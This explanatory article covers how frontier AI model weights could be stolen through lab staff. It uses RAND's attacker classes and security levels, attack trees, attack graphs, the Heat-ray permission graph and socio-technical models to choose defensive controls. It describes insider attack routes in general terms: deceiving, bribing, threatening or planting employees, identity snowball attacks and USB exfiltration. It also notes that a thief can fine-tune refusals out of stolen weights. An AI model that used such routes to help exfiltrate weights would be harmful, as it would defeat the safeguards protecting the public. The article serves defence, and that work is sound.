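# Attack trees and the theft of AI model weights through lab staff: what can be enumerated and which access controls follow

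## What does it mean to steal model weights through a lab's staff?

Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does well on its training data, and they end up holding almost everything the model has learned. The weights are stored in files on the developer's servers. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly keep those files private and sell access to the model over the internet. Stealing the weights means getting a copy of the files without the lab's permission.

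An outsider can try to steal model weights by technical means alone, such as exploiting a flaw in the lab's software, or can go through the lab's staff. Some of the staff who train the model, test it, run it for customers or maintain the machines can access the weights, or can access systems that can reach them. An outsider who tricks, pays or threatens one of these people, or gets an accomplice hired, has far fewer defenses left to get past.

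### What the thief gets

The weights are worth stealing because they are the finished product. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by a nonprofit American research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs, along with the data collection and the research. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and must know the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. Labs find the architecture harder to guard than the weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights anyway. These prices date from 2024, but making a model is still far more expensive than running one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),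 a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework from weights to research ideas, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Someone who steals the weights can run and adapt the model straight away, whereas a stolen training method is useful only with chips, data and engineers, but can be used again for every later model. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned the technique before its publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

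Ideas and weights also leave a lab in different ways. Ideas live in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable are small enough to slip out in a conversation at a party. Nobody can memorize a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes of storage. So however an outsider wins over or fools an employee, at some point a very large amount of data has to move from one machine to another, or leave the building on a storage device. That gives the defenders of weights something to watch and to limit. (The line isn't perfectly clean, since the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.)

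An outsider can also try to imitate a model without touching its files. In distillation, someone sends the model a large number of requests through its public interface and trains another model on the answers. The result is a different model, which may fall well short of the original. In model extraction, the attacker tries to reconstruct the weights themselves from the model's responses. RAND lists both among the ways to steal weights because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. Neither needs help from the staff, so controls on employees won't prevent them. A lab still needs those controls, because limits on the public interface won't stop an employee who can copy the files.

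### Three kinds of insider

A deceived insider is an employee who helps an outsider without knowing it. For example, an engineer gets a message that seems to come from the company's IT desk and logs in on the page it links to, which gives the outsider the engineer's password.

A recruited insider knowingly helps the attacker for money, out of conviction or resentment, or under threat. For example, a technician with heavy debts might agree to copy files for payment.

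A planted insider takes a job at a lab to serve an outsider. For example, a foreign intelligence service might send a capable programmer to apply. The programmer would do ordinary, good work for a year and only then go after the files the service wants.

In all three cases the outsider ends up with an employee's authority. A lab's systems can check accounts, devices and permissions, but not motives. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers research on tampering with AI models, insiders can skip the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need because they start with valid credentials and know the systems. An outsider with a stolen login gets much of the same advantage. This is why RAND expects measures against insiders to also work against attackers who pose as employees or take over their devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count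 any transfer to an unauthorized party as unauthorized, whatever the employee's credentials allow.

Deceived, recruited and planted employees behave differently. A deceived employee is still loyal, and may notice the mistake and report it. A recruited employee has reason to hide their actions, and may know which ones the lab logs. A planted employee can choose a job that gives access to the weights.

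The number of people with access matters as well as their character. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, lead author on the RAND study, gives an invented example in which 50 employees can each read the full weights and the head of the lab is 98% confident in each of them. If each person stays honest with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks the weights is 1 − *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 50, that is about 64%. With ten people and the same level of trust, it falls to about 18%.

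The formula assumes that each employee's chance of leaking is independent of the others'. If the doubts about employees have a common source, such as a weak hiring process, leaks will tend to cluster, and the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that any one of the 50 can take the weights alone, which depends on how the lab has set up access. It covers only employees who might turn against the lab, but an outsider could also deceive any of the 50, however loyal they are.

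### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

The protection a lab needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The classes mark thresholds on a continuum, so a real group may fall between two of them, and each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere.

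| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
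| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider already has access | SL3 can likely stop them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
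| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

The levels are cumulative, and the top one offers a weaker assurance than the others. In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels are based on expert judgement rather than measurement, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

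RAND places insiders in category OC3 with criminal hacking groups. An insider has little money and often little skill at attacking computers, but is already inside the lab. The two groups are alike mainly in the investment needed for a robust defence, which RAND judged to be about the same for each, even though the measures only partly overlap.

A lab that stops at SL2 follows good industry practice throughout. It keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, requires hardware security keys for sensitive access and trains its staff. But it cannot claim to be safe from its own employees, because RAND left insiders out of SL2's threat model, while calling them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

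The boundary is less sharp for deceived insiders. Tricking employees takes few resources. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, who were thinking about research ideas, rated social engineering (getting access or information from a person by deception or persuasion) as feasible even for OC1 amateurs. Several SL2 measures, including hardware keys, are meant to counter it. SL2 therefore offers some protection against deception, but much less against an employee who knowingly helps an attacker.

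Classing an insider as OC3 can also understate the danger. The insider in RAND's definition has few resources, as a disgruntled employee would. When an intelligence service recruits or plants an employee, the operation has both the employee's access and the service's people and money. This looks more like OC4 or OC5, whose definitions include specialists in human intelligence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss operatives planted by states under the fourth level of their own scale, and say they remain difficult to detect even at that level. SL3 is best read as the lowest level at which a lab can begin to claim protection against insiders.

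### Why a stolen model is a safety problem

Trade-secret theft is mostly a dispute between companies, but the theft of a frontier model also affects the public because the stolen copy can be used without the developer's safeguards. Safeguards that run outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse and the power to close a customer's account, remain on the developer's servers. Others are in the weights themselves, chiefly the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Whoever holds the copy can remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further. The developer can't recall or repair a stolen copy.

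Bengio and colleagues compare a stolen model to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. They consider theft potentially worse because the stolen model is likely to be more capable, since closed models are on average ahead of open ones, and because a thief doesn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push a company to release its models carefully. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) extends the concern to models that a lab runs only for its own staff, which are also valuable targets. It considers insiders who may be working with foreign governments or criminal organizations.

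One objection is that the harm is short-lived. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the public may soon be able to download something as good as what the thief took. Nevo accepted part of this objection in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024. If the worry is which country leads in AI, a stolen model does lose value as newer ones appear, though it may still save the thief years. If the worry is that somebody uses the model to do something terrible, a better model elsewhere doesn't make the stolen one any less dangerous. That seems right unless an equally dangerous model becomes freely available, after which the earlier theft adds little danger. In that case, secrecy gives governments and companies time to prepare for the capability before everyone has it.

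Bengio and colleagues found that the security of model weights varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is almost word for word how RAND describes OC3, while others have made no public commitment. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. They report that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, although weights had leaked in other ways and AI companies had suffered other breaches.

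The clean record is only weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may not notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority. Three of the authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI labs, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper.

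To decide which controls to put in place, a lab needs some idea of how its weights could be stolen. RAND's catalogue of attack techniques is a start, but RAND doesn't claim that it is complete, and a real operation usually combines several techniques. An outsider might deceive one employee to get a login, use the login to find out who can reach the weights, and then try to recruit that person. A lab could know every technique in the catalogue and still overlook this combination. Can anyone list the routes through a lab's staff well enough to choose controls that block them?

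## How do attack trees and attack graphs list the routes to a target?

An attack tree is a diagram that starts from an attacker's goal and divides it into smaller goals until each one is a single action. An attack graph is a network of the positions an attacker can reach, with a link wherever one position leads to another. Security engineers use both to list the ways into a system and to decide which steps to block. People usually draw trees by hand, but software can build a graph from a description of the system.

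### Opening a safe

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, gave attack trees their name, although Mauw and Oostdijk point out in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005) that engineers already used similar diagrams called fault trees. The example in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) is a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, get the installer to fit it badly, or learn the combination. The attacker may find the combination written down, or else has to get it from someone who knows it, by bribery, blackmail, threats or eavesdropping. To eavesdrop, the attacker must both be able to listen and get somebody to say the combination aloud.

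The root of the tree is the goal, and the leaves, or basic steps, are the actions that the analyst doesn't divide any further. Every node above the leaves is either an OR node, which succeeds if any branch below it succeeds, or an AND node, which succeeds only if all of them do. In the safe tree, eavesdropping is an AND node and the others are OR nodes. In five of the nine basic steps, the attacker acts on a person rather than on the safe.

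Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. The tree showed that the length of the encryption key, which PGP's users argued about, hardly mattered, because recording what someone types is much easier than breaking the encryption. A tree also reveals what a system's designers assume. In Schneier's example, one assumption behind PGP is that nobody could successfully bribe the programmers.

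Schneier described all this informally. Mantel and Probst (2019) note that researchers criticized the ambiguity, and that later work removed it. The main step was Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, in which a tree stands for a set of attacks and each attack is a collection of basic steps. Anyone can produce the set by working upwards from the leaves:

- A leaf gives one attack, which consists of that step alone.
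- An OR node puts the attacks of all its branches into one list.
- An AND node takes one attack from each branch and joins them, in every possible combination.

If one half of an AND node has three attacks and the other has four, the node has twelve. The safe tree has eight attacks. Seven are single steps, and the eighth combines the two halves of eavesdropping. Two analysts can group the same steps differently and draw trees that look nothing alike, but under this definition they can check whether the trees mean the same thing by comparing their lists of attacks.

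*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) describes a tree by its minimal attacks, which stop working if the attacker leaves out any step. Extra steps never make a successful attack fail, so the minimal attacks determine all the other successful ones. Nine steps can form 512 combinations. Of these, 509 would open the safe, and each of them contains at least one of the eight minimal attacks.

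A cut is the defender's counterpart, a set of steps that leaves no route to the goal if the defender blocks all of them. It has to include at least one step from every minimal attack. For the safe, that means blocking all seven single-step attacks and one of the two steps in eavesdropping, eight steps in total. The defender has to block every branch of an OR node but only one branch of an AND node, and can choose which.

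### The cheapest attack and the likeliest one

An analyst can attach a number to each basic step and combine the numbers up the tree to get a value for the goal. The patent *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (Schneier, 1998) sets out the safe tree in full and gives each step a cost to the attacker and a chance of success. Schneier made the figures up to illustrate the method.

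| Basic step | Cost to the attacker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Find the combination written down | $75,000 | 30% |
| Bribe someone who knows it | $60,000 | 25% |
| Blackmail someone who knows it | $100,000 | 15% |
| Threaten someone who knows it | $20,000 | 15% |
| Listen to a conversation | $20,000 | 60% |
| Get someone to say the combination | $40,000 | 20% |
| Pick the lock | $30,000 | 70% |
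| Cut the safe open | $10,000 | 80% |
| Get the installer to fit it badly | $100,000 | 15% |

To find the cheapest attack, an analyst gives each AND node the total cost of its branches and each OR node the cost of its cheapest branch. Eavesdropping therefore costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. The cheapest way to get the combination from a person is to threaten them, which costs $20,000. Finding it written down costs more, so learning the combination also costs $20,000. The other options at the root are picking the lock for $30,000, cutting the safe open for $10,000 and the bad installation for $100,000, so the cheapest attack is to cut the safe open.

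To find the attack most likely to succeed, the analyst multiplies the chances at an AND node and takes the largest at an OR node. Eavesdropping has a 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% chance of success, so bribery, at 25%, is the best way to get the combination from a person. Finding the combination written down has a 30% chance, and cutting the safe open has the highest chance of all, at 80%.

That 80% is the chance of success for an attacker who tries only one method. One who tries every method is more likely to succeed. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one branch of an OR node works is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, with one factor per branch. This gives 52% for getting the combination from a person, 67% for learning it by any means and 98% for opening the safe. (The patent suggests adding the chances at an OR node, which would give 262% here. Adding is correct only when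 no two branches can both succeed.) The 98% holds only if a failed attempt leaves the attacker free to try the others. Someone who turns down a bribe may call the police, which would end the other attempts too.

The calculation also shows what a countermeasure would achieve. In the 1999 article the prices of bribes and threats are swapped, and bribery, at $20,000, is the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. Schneier supposes that the owner gives the person who knows the combination a raise, which increases the price of a bribe to $80,000. The cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to threats. So the raise makes the safe somewhat harder to open and puts the employee in more danger.

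Which routes are realistic also depends on the attacker. In Schneier's examples, bored graduate students won't resort to blackmail, but organized criminals will risk prison. An analyst can remove the branches that a given attacker can't afford or wouldn't try. For an AI lab, the analyst could use RAND's classes of attacker, which include budgets and team sizes, to decide which branches to remove.

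### When the simple calculation goes wrong

Working up the tree is quick, since the analyst visits each node once. But Mauw and Oostdijk showed that the result is reliable only if the rule for AND nodes distributes over the rule for OR nodes, as multiplication distributes over addition. The rules for finding the cheapest attack meet this condition because *a* + min(*b*, *c*) always equals min(*a* + *b*, *a* + *c*), so the analyst gets the same answer from the tree as from the list of attacks.

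Mauw and Oostdijk found that the cost of defending against every attack fails the test. Suppose a burglar needs a key and either of two door codes, and that protecting the key costs 3 while protecting each code costs 2. On the tree, the defender can protect the key for 3 or both codes for 4, so the lowest cost is 3. The list contains two attacks, the key with the first code and the key with the second. The cheapest way to stop each attack is to protect its code, which costs 4 in total. The tree gives the better answer here because protecting the key once stops both attacks. A defender who fixes each attack on a list in the cheapest way can therefore pay too much.

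A more common problem arises when one step appears in several branches. Suppose a burglar has to get through two doors. Picking the first lock costs 3, picking the second costs 4, and a master key that opens both costs 2. Calculating from the bottom of the tree up, we find that the master key is the cheapest way through each door, so the total is 2 + 2 = 4. But the burglar only has to get the key once, so the true cost is 2. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use these costs to show why the method fails. Each node's calculation covers only what lies below it, so it can't account for a step already counted in another branch.

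Whether counting a repeated step twice is a mistake depends on whether the attacker has to do it twice. Mauw and Oostdijk allow a step to occur twice in the same attack and count its cost each time. That is right for a bribe that the attacker has to pay again for every favour, but a key or a password only has to be obtained once. When once is enough, the simple method makes the system look safer than it is, because it overstates the attack's cost and, by multiplying in the same probability twice, understates its chance of success.

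Exact methods can be slow. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding a smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree. Their own method turns the tree into a binary decision diagram, which takes the basic steps in a fixed order, branches on whether the attacker takes each one, and merges branches that continue in the same way. An algorithm then visits each point of the diagram once to find the cheapest attack, or the ten cheapest. These diagrams are often compact, but in the worst case their size grows exponentially with the number of basic steps. To save time, the researchers separately analyse any part of the tree that shares no steps with the rest.

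Counting the same step twice does not affect the answer to some questions. To find the skill an attack needs, for example, the analyst takes the highest skill at an AND node and the lowest at an OR node. More realistic questions can be harder to answer. Jürgenson and Willemson calculated an attacker's exact expected gain from a tree with several values at each step, and found that the computation grows exponentially.

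Mauw and Oostdijk define attacks without any order of steps, but a burglar has to enter the building before opening the safe. A sequential AND node adds this order by requiring its branches to succeed from left to right. If one part of an attack takes three days and another takes five, the attack takes five days under an ordinary AND node that allows both at once and eight under a sequential one. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues extended the simple calculation to trees with ordered steps, provided that no step is shared. They left finding an efficient method for trees with both ordered and shared steps as an open problem.

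That combination is likely in an attack through a lab's staff, where one stolen login may open several systems and some steps must come before others. In a tree small enough to read, an analyst can list the attacks and check them one by one. It is risky to trust a number that software has calculated for a large tree using the simple rules.

### Putting defences into the tree

A plain attack tree shows only the attacker's side. The tree in Schneier's patent for a university payment card has notes beside some steps, giving a countermeasure and the cost of defeating it. *Attack–Defense Trees* (2014), by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, makes defences part of the tree. A defence can appear at any level, with an attack on it below, then a defence against that attack, for as many rounds as the analyst wants to consider. One defence in *How to open a locked door?*, a small example from the Luxembourg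 research group SaToSS, is a reinforced door.

The attack tree for the safe shows why some defences are worth more than others. The pay raise in Schneier's example only changed the price of one step. Suppose instead that the owner splits the combination between two employees, so that neither can open the safe alone. Bribery, previously a single step, becomes an AND node with two bribes below it. With the patent's figures, the cost rises from $60,000 to $120,000 and the chance of success falls from 25% to about 6%. Threats and blackmail also get harder, because every attack that relied on one person knowing the whole combination now needs a second person.

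The 6% figure is correct only if the two employees' answers are independent. If one of them can persuade the other, or a single story would fool both, the true figure is higher. Cutting the safe open still costs $10,000.

### Letting software find the routes

Red teams, the specialists an organization hires to attack its own systems, used to draw attack graphs by hand. Jha, Sheyner and Wing called this tedious and error-prone in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002). In the same year, Sheyner and colleagues described a tool that draws the graph automatically. Their paper also appears in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004), a report on research for the US Air Force.

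The tool is based on model checking, a technique developed to find errors in computer chips and communication protocols. The analyst first describes the network as a set of facts, such as which machines can connect to which and what access the intruder has on each. The complete set of facts at one moment is called a state. The analyst then describes each attack technique as a rule, with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. Finally, the analyst specifies a state that must never occur, such as one in which the intruder controls the database server.

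A model checker tests whether that state can occur, and an ordinary one stops at the first sequence of steps that leads to it. The researchers changed theirs to keep every state from which the intruder can still reach the goal, and all the links between those states. They proved that the resulting graph contains every successful attack the model allows, and only states and links that are part of one.

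Their first network had two target machines, a firewall, an intrusion detection system and four attack techniques. Describing it took 91 yes-or-no facts, which allow 2⁹¹ possible states, but the intruder could reach only 101 of them, and the tool ran in about five seconds. The researchers then added two machines, four techniques and some other details. The number of reachable states rose to 6,190, the graph had 68,364 links, and the run took two hours. Most of that time went into building the graph, and the model checking took only five minutes. Computers are much faster now, but a roughly sixtyfold increase in states after adding two machines suggests that the method would scale poorly to a company with thousands.

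The finished graph let the researchers look for cuts. For three of the four techniques, blocking that one alone kept the intruder from the database. Blocking only the fourth left a route open, but the intruder could no longer take it without setting off an alarm.

Small cuts like this are hard to find in general. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* shows that choosing the smallest set of security measures is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to pick the fewest items that include at least one from every list. This problem is also NP-hard. A faster method blocks techniques one at a time until no route is left. This always produces a cut, but some of the blocked techniques may be unnecessary, so an analyst should then try removing each one from the cut.

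The researchers also used the graph to compare two places for a new alarm. They assigned each technique a chance of detection, which they admitted was arbitrary, and calculated that an intruder who made the best choices would get through unnoticed 20% of the time. A new monitor on the connection between the two target machines cut this to 2.5%, while one on the database machine cut it only to 16%. The exact figures mean little, but the comparison is useful. The connection had no other monitoring, which an administrator looking at one machine at a time could easily miss.

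### Facts instead of states

The number of states grows so quickly because each state describes the whole network. Suppose an intruder can break into ten machines in any order. Every combination of captured machines is a separate state, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and more than 3.6 million orders in which to capture all ten machines. The order usually doesn't matter to the defender, who wants to know which machines the intruder can capture and how.

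MulVAL, a tool by Ou and colleagues, works with individual facts. Its rules are written in Datalog, a simple logical language, and have the form "if the intruder can run programs on machine A, A can reach machine B, and B has a certain flaw, then the intruder can run programs on B". The software applies the rules until they produce no new facts. Each fact appears once, with links to the facts it depends on, so the ten machines need ten facts about the intruder's control instead of 1,024 states. The result closely resembles an attack tree with shared branches. A rule works as an AND node, because all its conditions must hold, and a fact that any of several rules can produce works as an OR node.

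This only works if the intruder never loses an advantage, so that a fact in the model stays true once it becomes true. That assumption is reasonable for an unnoticed software flaw, but less reasonable for an attack through people, where an employee may report a strange message and the lab may then close the account. A model that ignores such setbacks will include some routes that would fail in practice, which is better for a defender than leaving out routes that would work.

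### Heat-ray: a map of logins and permissions

The graphs so far consist mostly of software flaws, but an intruder who has an employee's login may not need any. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studies what it calls identity snowball attacks. When somebody logs in to a computer, the computer gets the authority to act for them, so an intruder who controls it can act for them too. If that person administers other machines, the intruder can take those over and use the authority of whoever is logged in there. The attack needs only one compromised machine to start, and the paper lists social engineering and insiders among the ways an intruder might get it.

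Heat-ray is the tool that the three authors, all at Microsoft, built to contain such attacks. Its graph has machines, accounts and security groups as nodes, and a link means that one node can control another. There are four kinds of link:

- from a machine to an account that logged in to it
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account to a machine it administers
- from a group to a machine that its members administer

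If a path leads from one machine to another, an intruder on the first can take over the second. An administrator can remove a link by, for example, taking someone out of a group.

The researchers applied this to one large organization, using eight and a half days of records from March 2007. The graph had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million links, including about 3.7 million group memberships. They randomly picked 1,000 machines that somebody had logged in to and counted how many others an intruder could reach from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could reach more than 1,000 others.

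That calculation assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder who waits long enough will be present when they do. The researchers also tried the opposite assumption, that nobody logs in again and a person's authority disappears from a machine immediately. Even then, from a typical starting point, the intruder controlled more than 700 machines within a day. This exposure had built up unplanned, as administrators granted permissions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, with no way to see their combined effect.

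Choosing which of the millions of links to remove is the difficult part. Heat-ray looks for a sparse cut, a set of links that is easy to remove and separates many pairs of machines. It tries to minimize the total difficulty of removing the links divided by the number of pairs they separate. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so the program solves an easier version in which it can cut a link partly, and it samples paths from up to 1,000 starting points instead of tracing every path. It then scores each link by how many of the shortest paths run through it.

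Removing a link inconveniences the people who use it, and no computer record shows that inconvenience. Heat-ray estimates it from an administrator's decisions. In each round, the administrator sees 900 suggested removals and marks each link as worth cutting, worth keeping or neither. Keeping a link implies that the inconvenience of removing it outweighs the benefit, and cutting it implies the reverse. A machine-learning program uses these answers to estimate the inconvenience of removing every other link, based on how many machines, accounts and groups connect to each end. The next round contains fewer suggestions that would stop people from doing their work.

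The number of starting machines that led to more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten, a 96% reduction overall. The ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 1,745 changes. The first improvements came largely from changes to a few machines on which groups of several thousand people had administrator rights. Later improvements came mostly from asking people with powerful accounts to log in only on their own computers.

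Dunagan and colleagues also tried some rules of thumb, with similar limits on the number of suggestions.

| Method | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that still led to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Restrict powerful accounts to one machine each | over 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from the groups with the widest reach | over 503 |
| Both rules together | over 240 |
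| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

The rule about groups removed rights from 167 groups, slightly more than the 160 Heat-ray found, but achieved much less. The result depended on where the groups sat in the network, which can't be seen by examining them one by one.

This evidence comes from one organization in 2007, and the 96% is a measurement on the graph, not a count of attacks that failed. The researchers themselves judged which changes were acceptable, using guidelines worked out with administrators. But they compared every method on the same graph, so the gap between Heat-ray and the rules of thumb is more convincing than the 96%.

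Heat-ray tries to break up the whole network because it is meant for an organization that must avoid losing large numbers of ordinary machines. A lab protecting model weights has a problem closer to MulVAL's examples, which, as Dunagan and colleagues note, are about protecting particular machines or files. When the target is known and the defender can remove each link separately, the set of links that blocks every route with the least total effort is a minimum cut, which computers can find quickly even in very large graphs.

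Heat-ray's graph also has no AND nodes. Any single path is enough for the intruder, so the graph can't represent a requirement that two people approve a download. To assess how much that requirement helps, a lab needs an attack tree or rules like MulVAL's.

Companies now sell tools that map permissions in a similar way for defensive audits. SpecterOps (2025), which sells one, says that organizations nearly always begin by restricting access to their most privileged accounts. The maps also need protection. Dunagan and colleagues said they had analysed only one organization in detail because the data amounted to a guide to breaking into its machines.

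### Every route in the model

The proof that the 2002 tool's graph is complete applies only to the model. The graph contained every attack that the intruder could build from four techniques on the machines the analysts had described. If a fifth technique existed, or the analysts had forgotten to list a machine, the proof would still have held, but the graph would have missed any attack that relied on the omission. Heat-ray has similar gaps, since it leaves out software flaws and any login outside the days it covers. Sommestad and Sandström's *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* describes how attack graph tools commonly take their information from a vulnerability scanner. Anything the scanner overlooks is also missing from the graph.

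Trees drawn by hand don't have even this guarantee, because they contain only the branches the analysts thought of. Schneier recommended passing the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this over several months if necessary, but still warned of "the chance that you forgot about an attack". A language model may well suggest some missing branches, but its suggestions need checking, just as a colleague's do, and a lack of new suggestions doesn't prove that the tree is complete.

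The patent deals with this by adding a branch marked "unknown attack" to the OR nodes. The analyst gives it a low cost after a short search for attacks and a high one after a long search. The branch goes only under OR nodes because missing an alternative makes the system less safe than it looks, whereas missing something the attacker also needs would make it safer. In the safe example, an unknown attack at $5,000 would become the cheapest route and halve the figure at the root, which would then depend on a guess about how thorough the analyst had been. That isn't very satisfying, but it is more honest than leaving the branch out, which amounts to assuming that an unknown attack would cost more than any known one.

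Cuts have the same weakness, because a cut blocks every route in the model but an unlisted route may go around it. For example, blocking one way of deceiving an employee doesn't stop a way that nobody has thought of. A limit on outgoing data is harder to avoid because every thief has to get the files out. It can stop even routes that are missing from the tree, as long as it covers every way out of the lab's systems.

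## Can people be represented in an attack model?

Attack graphs built from scanner data leave out much of what people do. A list of software flaws doesn't show that an employee can carry a device into a locked room, hold a door open for a colleague or pick up someone else's printout. In *Portunes*, Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel cite a US study of insider crime in banking and finance in which 87% of the attacks needed no technical knowledge and 26% used physical means or another employee's account.

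A socio-technical model puts rooms, people, devices and data in one graph, and software searches the graph for ways to break a rule such as "only staff may enter". These models are good at finding routes that cross between the building and the computer network, but much weaker at estimating how likely a particular person is to be deceived or recruited.

### Rooms, people and data in one graph

Christian Probst and René Rydhof Hansen published an early model of this kind in 2008. *Invalidating Policies using Structural Information* (Kammüller and Probst, 2013) describes the model as a graph with one layer for the building and one for the computer network, with links between places that coincide, such as an office and the computer in it. Access rules on the nodes state who may enter a room or read and write data there.

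Kammüller and Probst tried the model on a rule that certain data must not leave the organization. They turned the rule into its opposite, "the file gets outside", and had a model checker search for a sequence of actions that makes this true. In one sequence, a user prints a secret file and leaves it on the printer, and the janitor picks it up and takes it out of the building. Both go only where they are allowed to go. The researchers suggest reminding users to collect secret printouts and delaying the janitor's access to the printer room while any are still there.

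Portunes, a model from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, has three layers: spaces, physical objects (including people) and data. Built-in constraints keep it realistic. For example, a laptop can be in a room but not the other way round. A person can move only to a neighbouring space, while data can be copied anywhere the access rules permit. People also have access rules, which represent trust, such as an employee's willingness to accept an object from a certain colleague.

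Dimkov and colleagues formalize rules such as "only an employee can enter the secure room". In their logic, this means that no one other than the employee ever moves into the room. The lock on the door enforces a slightly different rule, because it admits anyone who acts on the employee's authority. If the employee invites an outsider in, the lock works as designed but the organization's rule is broken.

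The paper's main example doesn't break that rule. The employee accepts a USB stick from a colleague, takes it into the room and plugs it into the server, and malicious software on the stick copies the data to a machine elsewhere. Each door and device allowed only what its own rule permits, but the copying breaks the organization's rule that the data must never leave the server. The full search covered 600 states, but only 16 when the researchers assumed, as MulVAL does, that nobody loses an ability they have gained.

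TREsPASS, an EU-funded research project, took the idea further. According to its description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it would combine technical knowledge with social science on how likely people are to fall for social engineering. *The Attack Navigator* (Probst, Willemson and Pieters) compares the result to a car's navigation system. The map contains locations, people, assets, access rules and computer processes, and the program returns every route to the attacker's goal as an attack tree. Network scanners supply some of the map, but the rules people follow come largely from documents and interviews. *The Navigation Metaphor in Security Economics* (Pieters, Barendse and colleagues) describes a case study of services delivered to homes through a television, for which the map also had to include the provider's many partners.

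In a small example by Probst and colleagues, Alice wants a secret from a locked safe. Bob has a key, and another is on a shelf. The map shows that Alice needs a key and where the keys are, but not how to get one from Bob. The program gets those methods from a library of attack patterns. The pattern for getting an object from a person has two branches, theft and social engineering, and the pattern for getting a person to do something adds threats, blackmail and bribery. Keeping these details out of the map makes it easier to draw, and organizations can share the patterns.

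### From a rule to the ways of breaking it

*Attack Tree Generation by Policy Invalidation* (2015), by Ivanova, Probst and colleagues, gives the procedure in full. Its example has a customer, Alice, and a carer, Charlie, whose employer forbids staff to withdraw money with a customer's card. The software derives the possible violations in four steps:

1. It looks for people who could break the rule. The rule needs an employee and a customer who owns a card, and the only match is Charlie and Alice, so Charlie becomes the attacker.
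2. It looks for places where the forbidden act is possible. The only one is the cash machine.
3. It works out what Charlie lacks and where he could get it. Anyone can walk up to the machine, but a withdrawal takes Alice's card and PIN. Alice has both at home, and the PIN is also stored on the card. The home admits only people Alice trusts, so Charlie has to pass for one of them. Each missing item starts another search of the same kind.
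4. It adds the last actions, which are going to the machine and taking the money.

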